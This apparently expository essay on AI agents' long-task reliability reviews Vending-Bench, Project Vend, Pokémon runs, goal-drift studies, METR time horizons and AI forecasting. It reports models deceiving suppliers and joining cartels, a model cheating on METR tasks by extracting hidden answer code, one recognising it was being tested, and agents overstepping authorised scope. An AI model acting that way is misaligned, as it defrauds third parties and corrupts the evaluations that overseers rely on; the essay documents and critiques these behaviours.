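Persistence has improved. Andon Labs found that the top models keep using their tools at a steady rate all year, with no sign of deterioration. The spread between runs also suggests that probably none of the ten leading models in September had a collapse like those of early 2025. Each score is an average of five runs with a margin of error, and these models' margins were between 5% and 19% of their averages. A single run stuck near $500 would have pushed even the standard error, the smallest margin in common use, above 20%.

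How the agents compare with people is less clear. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* cites an Andon Labs estimate that a strong human strategy could earn about $63,000 a year, and says that even the top models earn only a small fraction of what a skilled person could. But that estimate is a calculation, and nobody has earned the money. The volunteer in the first version gained $344 in 67 days, a pace of less than $2,000 a year. The comparison is rough, because the rules have since changed and the volunteer was a beginner. Still, the restated paradox is about what ordinary people find easy, and by that standard the leading agents are probably ahead. They more likely fall short of $63,000 because they lack skill at buying and pricing than because they can't keep going.

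Newer models don't always do better. In Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026), Claude Opus 5.5 made $9,235, while its predecessor, Opus 5, made $11,182. GPT-6 Sol made $14,428 and used about $104 in computing fees.

All three models named in that title deceived their suppliers. Opus 5.5 multiplied the prices it had paid by about 0.79 and told a new supplier that its previous distributor had charged these lower amounts. GPT-6 Sol kept goods nobody had charged it for. Grok 4.7 wrote in its notes a policy of hiding duplicate shipments. Models often misremember prices, so Andon Labs counted a false statement as a lie only if the true figure was in the model's context window or its reasoning showed that it had made the number up.

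It's debatable whether this is a failure to stay on task. Under the agent's instructions, only its bank balance counts, and lying to suppliers serves that goal. But staying on task also means keeping to limits, and most employers would expect a manager to avoid fraud without being told. Earlier agents were barely coherent enough to carry out such a policy for months. There has been some improvement, at least on price-fixing. In a version where several agents run competing machines at one location, Opus 5 proposed or joined a cartel in all six of its games, while Opus 5.5 considered collusion about thirty times and never took part.

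The test is also losing some of its value because models know about it. According to an Andon Labs account relayed by 新智元, Claude Fable 5.2 remembered from the original paper how the simulation calculated demand. It took a supplier's bankruptcy for a trap and customers' complaints for exam questions. It placed only small orders and paid about 40% more than necessary for the same goods. It finished twelfth with $9,628, a score that would have put it sixth in late September. Andon Labs thought caution explained only part of the poor result. *AutoVend* (2026), an October benchmark covering machines at several sites, points out a related difficulty, which is that a final result reveals little about why an agent succeeded or failed.

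### A shop with real customers

Anthropic and Andon Labs tried the same job with real goods in the spring of 2025. For about a month, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, under the name Claudius, ran a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. According to Willison's *Project Vend*, it had web search, a notes tool, control over prices and a Slack channel for talking to customers. People at Andon Labs did the physical work.

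Claudius quickly found suppliers for unusual requests, but it lost money. Employees talked it into giving discounts and into selling tungsten cubes, a popular joke purchase, at a loss. When one employee pointed out that nearly all its customers were getting the staff discount, it announced an end to discounts but was offering them again within days. It also briefly claimed to be a person in a blue blazer. Anthropic concluded in its report on the month, *Project Vend*, that it "would not hire Claudius" to run such a business.

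Claudius was still trading at the end of the month, so persistence was not its main problem. It failed to stay on task, since it had been told to make a profit but gave discounts to almost anyone who asked. It also failed to recover from errors, acknowledging that the discounts were a mistake and then offering them again.

Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes the second phase, in which the company switched to newer models and gave Claudius customer-tracking software, an AI manager, and a rule that it had to check costs and delivery times before quoting a price. The business grew to a second machine in San Francisco and others in New York and London. Anthropic's profit records show that weeks with losses largely disappeared. Nobody can say how much of this came from the better models, because the tools and procedures changed at the same time. The extra help doesn't disqualify the result,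 since a checklist makes a human shop assistant more reliable too, but people had found the recurring mistakes and written the rules against them.

The Decoder's *Anthropic's AI store makes money while debating eternal transcendence* reports that customers could still manipulate Claudius and that it still made legal mistakes. For example, it was interested in a contract to buy onions later at a fixed price, which a 1958 US law forbids. Claudius and its AI manager also sometimes spent the night exchanging messages about eternity.

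A similar kiosk at the offices of the Wall Street Journal did much worse. It began with $1,000, and according to Futurism, the agent in charge ruined it by ordering a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and a live fish. The journalists had good reason to see what they could get it to buy, so this was a harsher trial than an ordinary shop would face. But it exposed the agent to prolonged persuasion, which Vending-Bench leaves out, even though its simulated customers can demand refunds.

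Andon Labs has since put more money at risk. Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026) describes Luna, a Claude-based agent that manages a San Francisco shop with two human employees. Luna received $100,000 and a corporate credit card. The three-year lease costs $7,500 a month, so rent alone would use up the $100,000 in just over thirteen months.

### A game that children finish

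In the 1996 game Pokémon Red, the player walks between towns, collects creatures and uses them to win battles. Children finish it in a few dozen hours. David Hershey, who works at Anthropic, had Claude play it in public to see how it coped with work "over a very long period of time", as he told Engadget for *Claude isn’t a great Pokémon player, and that’s okay*. After more than a month and several attempts, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had not finished the game.

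Claude got stuck in Cerulean City as well as in the cave that Erdil described. The way out of the city leads through a house and down a path, and GamesRadar's *An AI's mission to teach itself Pokemon Red* reports that Claude spent dozens of hours looking for it. When Claude got through the house, it jumped off a ledge and landed back in the city.

Claude's poor vision explains some of this. Julian Togelius, who studies AI and games at New York University, says in NYU Tandon's *AI models compete in classic Pokémon game challenge* that a language model's first challenge is to understand what the pixels mean. A player that can't tell a ledge from a path will make mistakes even with a good memory. But a child who jumped off the wrong ledge would probably avoid it the next time. Claude kept making the same mistake for dozens of hours, so it must also have been failing at memory and error recovery.

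These failures are hard to separate because the model plays only through a harness, a program that shows it what is happening in the game, carries out its moves and stores its notes. Claude's harness supplied a screenshot and text, read from the game's memory, about the state of the game. The blog post *I replicated the vision only Pokemon run Anthropic showcased*, by qingze, lists the other aids on the public stream, which included a store of notes and a second copy of Claude that criticised them.

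Other systems had more help. Gemini 2.5 Pro completed Pokémon Blue, which is nearly identical to Red, in 2025, and a full run took it 406 hours. Its harness kept a text map of where it had been and let it call on specialised copies of itself to plan routes and solve boulder puzzles. GPT-5 finished Red that summer in 6,470 steps, also with a map. These wins show that the models could pursue a distant goal for thousands of steps when something else kept track of where they were. They don't show that the models had overcome poor vision or poor memory, because a map makes up for both.

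For this reason *Claude Plays Pokemon Opus 4.5 follow up* treats Claude's more modest harness as the best test of progress in the model itself. Claude finally won in May 2026 with Opus 4.7, but the harness had changed by then. A new tool let Claude zoom in on the screen, and another change made it quicker to escape random battles, which saved space in the context window. A commenter on *A year late Claude finally beats Pokemon* thought the quicker escapes had helped more than the zoom, which Claude seldom used at critical points. Nobody has settled how earlier models would have done with these aids, because each run is long and expensive.

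Opus 4.7 still got stuck often. *On getting unstuck* reports that the model, when asked about this, suggested a common cause was that it would write down a false belief and then proceed as though it were true. A model's explanation of its own behaviour is weak evidence, but this one is plausible. Claude has to rely on notes because the game far outlasts its context window. Once a wrong conclusion is in the notes, the observations that could have exposed it drop out of context while the conclusion stays. A larger memory doesn't fix this if nothing prompts the agent to doubt what it has stored, so the underlying problem is a failure of error recovery.

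Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026, apparently needed much less help. Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3* repeats Anthropic's claim that the model completed Pokémon FireRed, a 2004 remake of Red, with a "minimal, vision-only harness", meaning it worked from screenshots without text from the game's memory. If so, a model can now see and keep its place well enough to finish a game that children finish. The claim comes from the company that sells the model. Online walkthroughs may have helped, but Claude had those in early 2025 too.

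### Keeping to the assigned goal

An agent can run for months without looping and still end up pursuing a different goal from the one it was given. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report: Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents*, call this goal drift and tested for it with a simulated investment fund. The initial instructions gave the agent a goal, such as reducing emissions. The agent then traded shares over many rounds, with the information it needed available to it.

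In some runs, the researchers pressured the agent with messages urging it to pursue a competing goal, such as profit. In others, they told it to pursue the competing goal for a while as a means to the original one, for instance by making money first to invest in cleaner companies later. They then tested whether it would return to the original goal.

Drift was the difference between the agent's choices and those of a baseline without the pressure. As a simplified example, suppose an agent under no pressure puts 95% of its money into clean companies. If it puts in only 60% after a period of chasing profits, it has drifted by 35 percentage points. The measure also counts inaction, because an agent can drift by keeping shares it should have sold.

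All four models drifted to some degree, and they drifted more under adversarial pressure and when they had to change their behaviour after a long time. Drift differed widely between stronger and weaker models. The best agent, a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet with extra support for planning, kept almost perfectly to its goal for more than 100,000 tokens in the hardest setting. The same model had reported its vending fee to the FBI a few months earlier, so a model that stays on task may not recover well from errors.

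Arike and colleagues also found evidence that agents became more inclined to match patterns as their context filled up. After many rounds of buying for profit, the obvious way to continue is to do it again. Sinha and colleagues found a very similar effect with running totals, where earlier wrong answers made further wrong answers more likely. In the trading test, though, the earlier actions had been correct when the agent took them.

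*Inherited Goal Drift*, a follow-up from March 2026, used the same program on newer models. Most now resisted direct pressure to change goals, but many drifted when the researchers gave them a history in which a weaker agent had already drifted the same way. Only GPT-5.1 resisted consistently. This matters for ordinary use because one model may take over a job that another began, and an agent that reads its own old notes is in a similar position.

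Across all these tests, persistence has improved most. In February 2025 every model in Vending-Bench stopped selling before the end of its run, on average, and by September 2026 the best ones traded steadily for a year. Error recovery must have improved too, since Vending-Bench 2 includes many late deliveries and failed suppliers, but nobody has published how many mistakes agents made or what share they fixed. Progress at staying on task is the most uneven. Newer models keep to a goal despite messages with instructions to drop it, but some follow a bad example in their own history, and others pursue the goal so hard that they cheat. Persistence may have improved more partly because it was easier to measure. Developers can easily check whether an agent is still selling on day 300 and reward it, but someone has to read the agent's emails to find out that it invented a supplier's prices.

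## Professional work over hours and days, 2025 to 2026

Professional work takes far more expertise than running a vending machine. By early 2025 language models had much of that expertise but could seldom apply it for long. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) describes agents that struggled more with stringing actions together than with the skills or knowledge for single steps. They nearly always succeeded at tasks that take a person less than four minutes, but less than a tenth of the time at tasks that take more than about four hours. They also couldn't reliably do fairly low-skilled computer work, such as a remote assistant's. Karpathy had made much the same complaint four months earlier, without measurements.

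### What a time horizon measures

METR's horizons start from the working times of skilled people, who have about five years' experience on average and try to finish each task as quickly as they can. For most tasks it takes the geometric mean of the successful times, so a task that took one person an hour and another four hours counts as a two-hour task. It then fits a curve to each agent's results:

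chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)ᵏ)

Here t is the task's length in human time, h is the agent's 50% time horizon, and k sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. METR's January 2026 figures for Claude Opus 4.5 correspond to an h of 320 minutes and a k of about 0.7. With these values, the model has a 76% chance of completing a one-hour task and a 39% chance of completing a ten-hour one.

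A 12-hour horizon refers to tasks that would take a person about 12 hours. An agent might finish one in two or three, because agents are usually several times faster than people at the tasks they complete. METR counts 1,000 separate one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done 1,000 times, rather than as a 1,000-hour task, because 1,000 people could each do one. This rule makes the horizon a better test of persistence than the total amount of work an agent does.

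The people METR times have little or no background in the project, so they resemble new hires or freelancers. Someone who already knows the code would often be faster. The tasks are also tidier than most jobs, with clear instructions and results that a program can check. METR has found that agents do worse on messier tasks, and that their results drop substantially when their work is scored as a whole instead of by automatic tests.

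### From minutes to a working day

| Model | Date | 50% time horizon | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | released March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | released February 2025 | 60 minutes | 32 to 106 minutes |
| GPT-5 | released August 2025 | 214 minutes | 117 to 480 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | released November 2025 | 320 minutes | 170 to 729 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | released February 2026 | about 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |
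| Claude Mythos Preview | tested March 2026 | at least 16 hours | too long to measure reliably |

The first four rows come from METR's (2026) January update and predate a correction. In March, METR (2026) fixed a mistake in the penalty that keeps its fitted curves from becoming extreme. The fix lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20% and earlier models' by less, so GPT-5's figure could fall as low as 171 minutes and Claude Opus 4.5's as low as 256. The table's 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 is the corrected figure; METR had announced 14.5 hours in February.

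A change of 20% is small compared with the growth in the horizon, which doubled about eight times in the three years from GPT-4 to Claude Mythos Preview. The exact pace is less certain because it depends on the tasks used. METR calculated a doubling time since 2023 of 131 days with its enlarged task set of January 2026, compared with 165 days with its older set. The new tasks happened to lower GPT-4's score and raise GPT-5's, which made the trend steeper.

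By spring 2026 METR was running out of tasks long enough to test leading models. The Decoder reports that only five of METR's 228 tasks take a person 16 hours or more, so passing or failing one of them can change such a model's estimate a lot. Partly for this reason, Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, doesn't take METR's 12-hour estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 literally, despite working there. The range around that estimate runs from less than one working day to more than eight working days.

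METR also began testing models on work that is harder to score. In September, METR (2026) evaluated Claude Opus 5.5 on five difficult tasks. One was a restricted version of a contest to train a small language model as fast as possible, and another tested reasoning about conceptual arguments.

Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published a larger update on 20 November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, whose full title adds that the capabilities "are getting harder to measure". Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays MIT Technology Review's coverage, reports that METR added much longer tasks and found that some capabilities were still growing exponentially. Models did worse on work that required judgement. METR asked them to design new evaluations, and its staff considered none of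 the results useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

These failures don't fit the restated paradox very well, because designing a good evaluation is hard for people too, and METR employs specialists to do it. A model may be able to debug software for a simulated day and still be unable to think of a useful test, but most adults couldn't think of one either.

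### Three answers for one model

In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and got three very different results, depending on how it scored cheating. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods the task forbids. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. METR detected cheating more often in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same agent program.

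| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | not given |

METR's standard method counts cheating as failure. This may set the horizon too low, because a model that cheats on a task might have been able to do it honestly. Counting cheating as success credits the model with work it never did. Discarding the attempts that involved cheating left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that matter most, and the resulting range for the horizon extends to more than five years of full-time work.

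METR considers none of the three figures a robust measurement. Based on other benchmarks and the general trend, it concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far ahead of other leading models. It also believes that the wording of prompts and instructions affects how often a model cheats, so different instructions might have brought the three figures closer together.

Much of the disagreement is about staying on task. A model that spends hours breaking the rules to get a high score has persisted. That might satisfy an employer who cared only about the score, but it would not satisfy one who wanted working software. Of the three figures, only the 11.3-hour one requires the model both to persist and to follow the rules.

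### What lengthened the runs

METR's original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), attributes the growth in time horizons mainly to models becoming more reliable and adapting better to mistakes, along with improved reasoning and tool use. Developers produced these changes in behavior partly through training and partly through the programs they built around the models.

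The main change in training was reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable results. A developer gives the model a bug to repair, runs the software's tests, and rewards the attempts that pass. In July 2025 Agentica, a research project at Berkeley, and the company Together AI trained an open Qwen3 model this way on about 4,500 programming tasks. The share of bugs it fixed in a standard set of 500 rose from 23% to 42%. The leading companies seldom publish before-and-after results for their own models, so the method's contribution to METR's series can only be inferred, though fairly safely. Newsroom America notes that the method has driven gains in coding and mathematics but is harder to apply where success is poorly defined or slow to confirm. METR found in November that models were weak on such tasks.

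A long job can produce more text than a context window holds. One remedy is to have the model summarise the record when the window fills, then continue from the summary. OpenAI trained GPT-5.1-Codex-Max to do this and said in November 2025 that it had seen the model work on a task for more than 24 hours. METR put the model's 50% horizon at 173 minutes, compared with 138 for GPT-5 on the same tasks. The uncertainty ranges of the two estimates overlap almost completely, and the models differed in other ways, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of summarising. Still, a model that worked for more than 24 hours had a 50% horizon of under three hours, so an agent's running time is a poor guide to the difficulty of the work it can finish.

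Written notes have a modest measured effect. In September 2025 Anthropic reported results from its own test of agents that search for information over many steps. Deleting old search results from the context window improved performance by 29%, and adding a file of notes as well raised the improvement to 39%. Performance with the notes was about 8% higher than with deletion alone.

Two months later Anthropic described a more elaborate system for building software. In the first session, the agent writes a list of more than 200 features and marks them all as unfinished. In each later session, it reads the list and a progress file, builds one feature, tests it and leaves notes for the next session. Anthropic designed this to stop agents from attempting everything at once or declaring a half-built program complete. It gave no figures for how much the system helped. Notes can also do harm. While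 playing Pokémon, Claude wrote false claims in its notes and kept relying on them.

The largest measured gains came from dividing work among several agents, though only for some kinds of tasks. In June 2025 Anthropic reported that a lead agent with several helpers did 90% better on its internal research test than a single agent. The group used roughly four times as much text, and Anthropic found that on a similar test the amount of text alone explained most of the differences in performance. Yubin Kim and colleagues, at Google and MIT, ran a more controlled comparison in December 2025. Groups of agents with a coordinator did about 81% better than one agent on financial analysis, which splits easily into parts. On a planning task in which each step depended on the last, every kind of group did 39% to 70% worse than a single agent.

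Splitting up a task therefore helps least with the kind that METR counts as long. It may still matter a great deal in practice, because many big jobs can be split. The Russian technology site iXBT reports in *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) that by mid-October more than two thirds of OpenAI's researchers were running at least four agents at once, and over a tenth at least sixteen. The figures don't measure how much the extra agents achieve.

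### A compiler, a port and two papers

In February 2026 Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, described how sixteen copies of Claude Opus 4.6 had written a compiler, a program that turns source code into instructions a processor can run. The work took about two weeks, nearly 2,000 sessions and just under $20,000. The compiler had 100,000 lines of code and could compile the Linux operating system's kernel. Carlini didn't write the code, but he had to step in at least once to get the project moving again. When the agents tried to compile Linux, all sixteen hit the same bug, fixed it separately and overwrote each other's work. He had an existing compiler handle most of the files, so that each agent could work on different ones.

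Later in the year, one engineer supervised agents that ported Bun, a program for running JavaScript outside a web browser, from one programming language to another. The agents ported its 535,496 lines in 11 days, far less time than one person would need to do it by hand.

Both jobs suited agents unusually well because they divide into many parts and agents can check their results against someone else's working program. An agent that makes a mistake in a port can find it by running the old and new versions side by side. These projects are strong evidence that agents can persist for days and repair errors that show up, with a person available to reorganise the work.

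Research questions come with no such reference. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 the questions behind two unpublished papers for NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. The agents did all the engineering, but the original authors rejected both results. A run with GPT-5.6 Sol on one of the papers had much the same result. Two papers are a very small sample, and authors may prefer the answers they reached themselves. But they knew the questions better than anyone, and the agents fell short on something other than the engineering, which is the long and laborious part.

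### How much help agents still need

OpenAI has published the most detailed figures on agents in ordinary professional use, drawn from its own research staff. In September 2026 it reported that more than half of the successful agent tasks of four to eight hours still needed human intervention. *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI's November update, shows that the share of tasks agents completed on their own rose between March and October from 23% to 46% for work that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for work of four to eight hours.

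The company is evaluating its own product, and it warns that researchers may have changed which tasks they give to agents. The figures understate progress if researchers delegate harder work as agents improve, and overstate it if researchers have learned to pick tasks that agents do well.

Success also depended heavily on the kind of work. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, 35% of those that involved launching them, and 25% of those that involved writing code to serve finished models to users. They did better at monitoring than at skilled engineering, although the restated paradox implies that they should do badly at work like monitoring, which requires sustained attention and which people find dull but not difficult.

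Agents look weaker at recovering from errors. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* (2026) reports that agents often need close supervision because work that looks finished can contain mistakes that take people substantial effort to correct. A wrong conclusion from an experiment doesn't trigger an error message, so somebody has to read the report to find it.

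OpenAI's agents succeed half the time on tasks of at most about three hours, according to the company's figures, well below the 16 hours that METR had measured for Claude Mythos Preview in March. The writer Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, makes the gap look wider by using an 80% success rate. He calculates that agents succeed that often on tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, after raising OpenAI's figure to allow for unclear requests and faulty tools. Estimates derived from METR's benchmark are 41 times longer for Google and 33 times longer for OpenAI.

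Some of this gap comes from how it is measured. Naam cites an estimate that an expert in a field may work up to ten times faster than the people METR times, which would leave a factor of three or four to explain. The choice of an 80% threshold also matters, because success at OpenAI falls slowly as tasks get longer. It drops from 46% on tasks of two to four hours to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours, whereas a constant failure rate would lower it to about 21%. With such a gradual decline, agents reach 80% only on very short tasks, even if they complete many long ones. Naam is right that nobody should read METR's horizons as the length of job a company can safely hand over, and METR gives the same warning.

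In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, a test from outside the AI companies, Hong (2026) gave six models real tasks from Epoch AI. None met the standard Epoch expects of its employees, not even the two that lead Epoch's index of general capability.

Models did worse when the research firm SemiAnalysis tested them on GDPx, a benchmark of professional tasks in 11 fields with an eight-hour limit per task. Tamindir's *En İyi Yapay Zeka Ajanı Yeni Testte Yüzde 12'yi Geçemedi* (2026), a Turkish report on the test, lists Claude Opus 5.5 as the top scorer, at 12%. Every model scored zero in law. In finance, where the agent has to find what it needs among thousands of files, only Gemini 4 Carbon scored above zero.

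Those scores may understate what the models can do. Safety filters lowered the scores of Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, and Astra comes first if the three affected fields are left out. The tasks also came from 14 start-ups that sell training data to AI companies and so gain if models appear to have a lot left to learn. But a leading score of 12% is still far below what METR's chart alone would suggest, and searching a disorderly archive resembles ordinary office work much more than debugging a self-contained program does.

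### Karpathy's decade

Karpathy told Patel in October 2025 that agents would take about a decade because they weren't intelligent enough, couldn't use a computer well, and didn't remember what someone had told them. He had just written nanochat, a compact program for training a small language model, and had found agents of little use because they kept misreading his unusual code.

He also drew on his years leading Tesla's work on computer vision for driving. He said that a demonstration that works 90% of the time is only the first nine, and that each further nine, to 99% and then 99.9%, takes about the same amount of work. He meant this as a reason for patience. But by the simple formula for compounding errors, each extra nine lets an agent take on a task ten times as long. If nines are added at a steady pace, task length grows exponentially, which is roughly what METR's chart shows.

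In January 2026 he wrote that he had done about 80% of his programming himself in November, and that agents were doing about 80% of it by December. He particularly admired how they kept trying long after a person would have given up for the day, but he complained that they made wrong assumptions and carried on without checking them.

In the post where he said that coding agents had basically begun to work in December, he described asking an agent to set up software on a home computer to analyse video from his cameras. The agent worked for about half an hour, ran into several problems, looked up solutions and finished without his help. He thought this would have been a weekend project three months earlier. He added that agents still needed direction, and worked best when the task was well specified and he could test the result.

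In March he let an agent experiment on nanochat, a program that agents had been of little use with in October. Over two days it tried about 700 changes and found around 20 that helped, which cut the time to train a model to a set standard from 2.02 hours to 1.80. Each trial produced a number that showed whether the change had worked.

Karpathy had changed his mind about programming with good reason. But in 2024 he said that nobody would hire a model over a person for the most menial jobs. These examples all involve code that a computer can test, so they don't show how well he would expect an agent to do a menial job, such as working in a post room.

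### Persistence without limits

During 2026 developers reported agents pursuing tasks beyond their authorised scope, so agents' persistence can grow faster than their tendency to stay within that scope. An agent that gives up at the first obstacle rarely oversteps, but one that keeps trying other methods will eventually find one that its instructions forbid. Whether its next attempt is good error recovery or a breach depends on the limits it was given. The task's final result may not show whether the agent respected those limits, so a developer who rewards only the result will reward both.

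SemiAnalysis included a check on this in GDPx. Tamindir reports that models broke at least one task rule in 196 of 200 cybersecurity trials. The count doesn't distinguish trivial breaches from serious ones, so it overstates the problem if most were trivial.

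## What the record allows a forecaster to infer

Moravec's hard list includes five skills with datable histories. Machines have learned four of them well enough for ordinary use and are making progress on the fifth, handling objects. This record may be weak grounds for a forecaster to expect the same of persistence, because people chose the examples on the list. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, argued in January 2026 that the way they chose them creates the paradox.

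### The tasks nobody mentions

In *Fact checking Moravec's paradox*, Narayanan describes a test of the paradox: rating how hard each task in a sample is for people and for machines, then seeing whether the ratings run in opposite directions. Nobody has done this, and the hard part would be choosing the sample. Tasks fall into four groups, depending on whether they are easy or hard for people and easy or hard for machines, and AI researchers mostly discuss two of them.

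| | Easy for machines | Hard for machines |
|---|---|---|
| Easy for people | measuring how bright a picture is, playing tic-tac-toe | playing football |
| Hard for people | searching the web | predicting hit songs or share prices, reading undeciphered scripts |

Programmers solve thousands of problems like measuring brightness every day, and nobody writes papers about them. Predicting hit songs attracts little serious research because nobody makes progress. Football interests researchers because people show that it can be done, and web search gets investment because it is so useful. If researchers ignore tasks like measuring brightness and predicting hit songs, the tasks they do discuss will show a strong negative relationship between difficulty for people and difficulty for machines, whether or not one exists across all tasks.

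A hypothetical example shows how large this selection effect could be. Suppose people find 1,000 tasks easy, and machines find 900 of them easy and 100 hard. If researchers discuss 90 of the tasks that are hard for machines but only 9 of the easy ones, about 91% of the tasks they discuss are hard for machines, compared with 10% of all 1,000.

A defender of the paradox can give up the general claim and keep a narrower one about tasks already known to be easy for humans and hard for machines. People watched agents fail at persisting in 2024, so they didn't need a theory to know that agents were bad at it. A forecaster wants to know how long such a task stays hard for machines after people recognize this. The histories of speech recognition and driving are relevant to that question, but tic-tac-toe and hit songs are not.

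Given this reply, forecasters can still use old skills as precedents, but they can't use the paradox to predict which untried tasks will prove hard. The precedents are also biased toward tasks that machines couldn't do for decades, because those became famous and tasks that took only a year or two didn't. They therefore probably overstate the usual wait. A fairer sample could come from a list made for another purpose, such as the US government's catalogue of the tasks in each occupation, though it would leave out things nobody is paid to do.

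Narayanan also doubts that reasoning was ever easy for machines. Moravec had in mind programs like STRIPS, a planner from the early 1970s that could work out how to stack blocks. Such programs worked in closed domains, where somebody could state all the rules, and failed in open ones, which require common sense. Narayanan suggests that the limit on machine reasoning may be a lack of verifiers, meaning ways to check an answer. A chess program can learn from the results of millions of games, but a program that writes legal arguments has no immediate way to find out which ones are good.

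He thinks the paradox has falsely reassured people about the skills it classes as hard. Vision was a standard example until the breakthrough of 2012, and he says a similar breakthrough could come in robotics at any time. He advises people to prepare for abilities that already exist instead of predicting breakthroughs, since new technology takes a long time to spread. But his expectation of slow spread is also a forecast from precedents, since he bases it on factories, which took 40 years to replace steam with electricity, and Waymo, which took a long time to go from its first road tests to wide use.

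### Forecasts from what machines could not yet do

In *The New Division of Labor* (2004), the economists Frank Levy and Richard Murnane gave turning left across oncoming traffic as an example of a task computers could not take over. A driver making the turn responds to so many sights and sounds that Levy and Murnane found it hard to imagine anyone discovering the rules he follows. In October 2010 Google announced that its cars had driven 140,000 miles, mostly on public roads, with people ready to take control. Engineers had written some rules and let programs learn the rest from examples, so they did not have to write down everything a driver knows. Still, a truck driver who relied on the book in 2004 to plan a career would have done well, since driverless trucks were still rare more than twenty years later.

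Carl Frey and Michael Osborne, at Oxford, discussed that mistake in a 2013 study, which estimated that 47% of American jobs were at high risk of automation, perhaps within a decade or two. They expected machine learning to extend what computers could do, but thought that creative work, social skills and handling objects would limit automation. Handling objects has been an obstacle. Creative work was a worse guess, because by 2022 programs were producing illustrations and passable verse.

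Erdil (2025), in *What AI can currently do is not the story*, quotes their statement that computers depend on a programmer's ability to write rules for each contingency. He says deep learning proved this wrong. Their claim that computers would do relatively well where people could readily measure and evaluate success has held up better. Erdil points out that clear criteria still matter because they make reinforcement learning easier.

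Economists made a similar mistake in the following years, when the best networks classified pictures and predicted customers' behaviour. They called AI a "prediction machine" and expected more of the same. A 2016 table by Andrew Ng of what AI could do doesn't include answering questions, programming or mathematics. In 2024 the economist Daron Acemoglu estimated AI's effect on output over ten years from the tasks that existing systems could help with. As Erdil reconstructs the calculation, about 20% of work was exposed to language models, automating 23% of that would pay, and each automated task would cost about 15% less:

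20% × 23% = 4.6% of work

4.6% × (1 ÷ 0.85 − 1) = 0.8% more output

(Acemoglu's own figure was about 0.7%.) Erdil accepts this as an estimate for a better version of 2024's language models, but expects most of the gains to come from tasks those models couldn't do at all.

Other forecasters have expected progress much too soon. In 1965 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI, predicted that machines would be able to do any work a person can do within twenty years. Sergey Brin of Google said in 2012 that ordinary people would have access to self-driving cars within five years, but Waymo didn't open its service to the public until 2020, in one city. Elon Musk promised in 2016 that a Tesla would drive itself across America by the end of 2017, and in 2019 that there would be a million robotaxis in 2020. Brin and Musk had seen cars drive themselves but underestimated how long it would take to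 handle rare situations. Levy and Murnane had a poor theory of what was possible, but they were right to be cautious about the near future.

Erdil's alternative is to start from the human brain, which shows that a sufficiently good learning method exists. He assumes that finding one will take somewhere between the computation AI developers have already used, at most about 10³⁰ operations, and 10⁴⁵, his upper limit for evolution's own search. If every power of ten in that range is equally likely, and developers' cumulative computation grows a thousandfold by 2030, the chance of success by then is

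3 powers of ten ÷ (45 − 30) = 20%

He halves the 20% estimate to 10% because the model may be wrong, then says the true chance of human-level AI by 2030 is probably well above 10%, since developers can make up for a worse method with more computation. The 20% depends almost entirely on spreading the probability evenly over fifteen powers of ten. He has little evidence for that even spread beyond not knowing which values are more likely.

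Erdil grants that extrapolation works better for predicting the rate of progress on tasks machines can already do passably. In early 2025 it was debatable whether they could do long tasks that well. As of late 2026 they clearly can in software, but they may not yet in work that needs judgement.

### A date from the old skills

To predict a date from the history of the old skills, a forecaster has to choose a milestone. Suppose it is that businesses can give agents ordinary office tasks that would each take a person a day, and rely on the results without checking every one. This corresponds to reliable deployment of the old skills.

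The starting date is harder to choose. By 1972 Shakey, a robot at the Stanford Research Institute, could plan a series of moves with STRIPS, notice when a move had failed and replan. In 2023 AutoGPT ran GPT-4 in a loop on almost any goal, but it seldom finished anything substantial. Karpathy dated the first coding agents that basically worked to December 2025.

A forecaster's estimate of the waiting time depends on which precedents they use. The four old skills that reached reliable deployment took 24 to 33 years from a narrow first demonstration. When the demonstration was about as broad as the eventual use, the wait was 3 years for photographs, 7 for handwritten digits and 11 for Waymo's taxis.

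| Starting point | Adding 24 to 33 years | Adding 3 to 11 years |
|---|---|---|
| 1972, Shakey | 1996 to 2005 | 1975 to 1983 |
| 2023, AutoGPT | 2047 to 2056 | 2026 to 2034 |
| End of 2025, coding agents | end of 2049 to end of 2058 | end of 2028 to end of 2036 |

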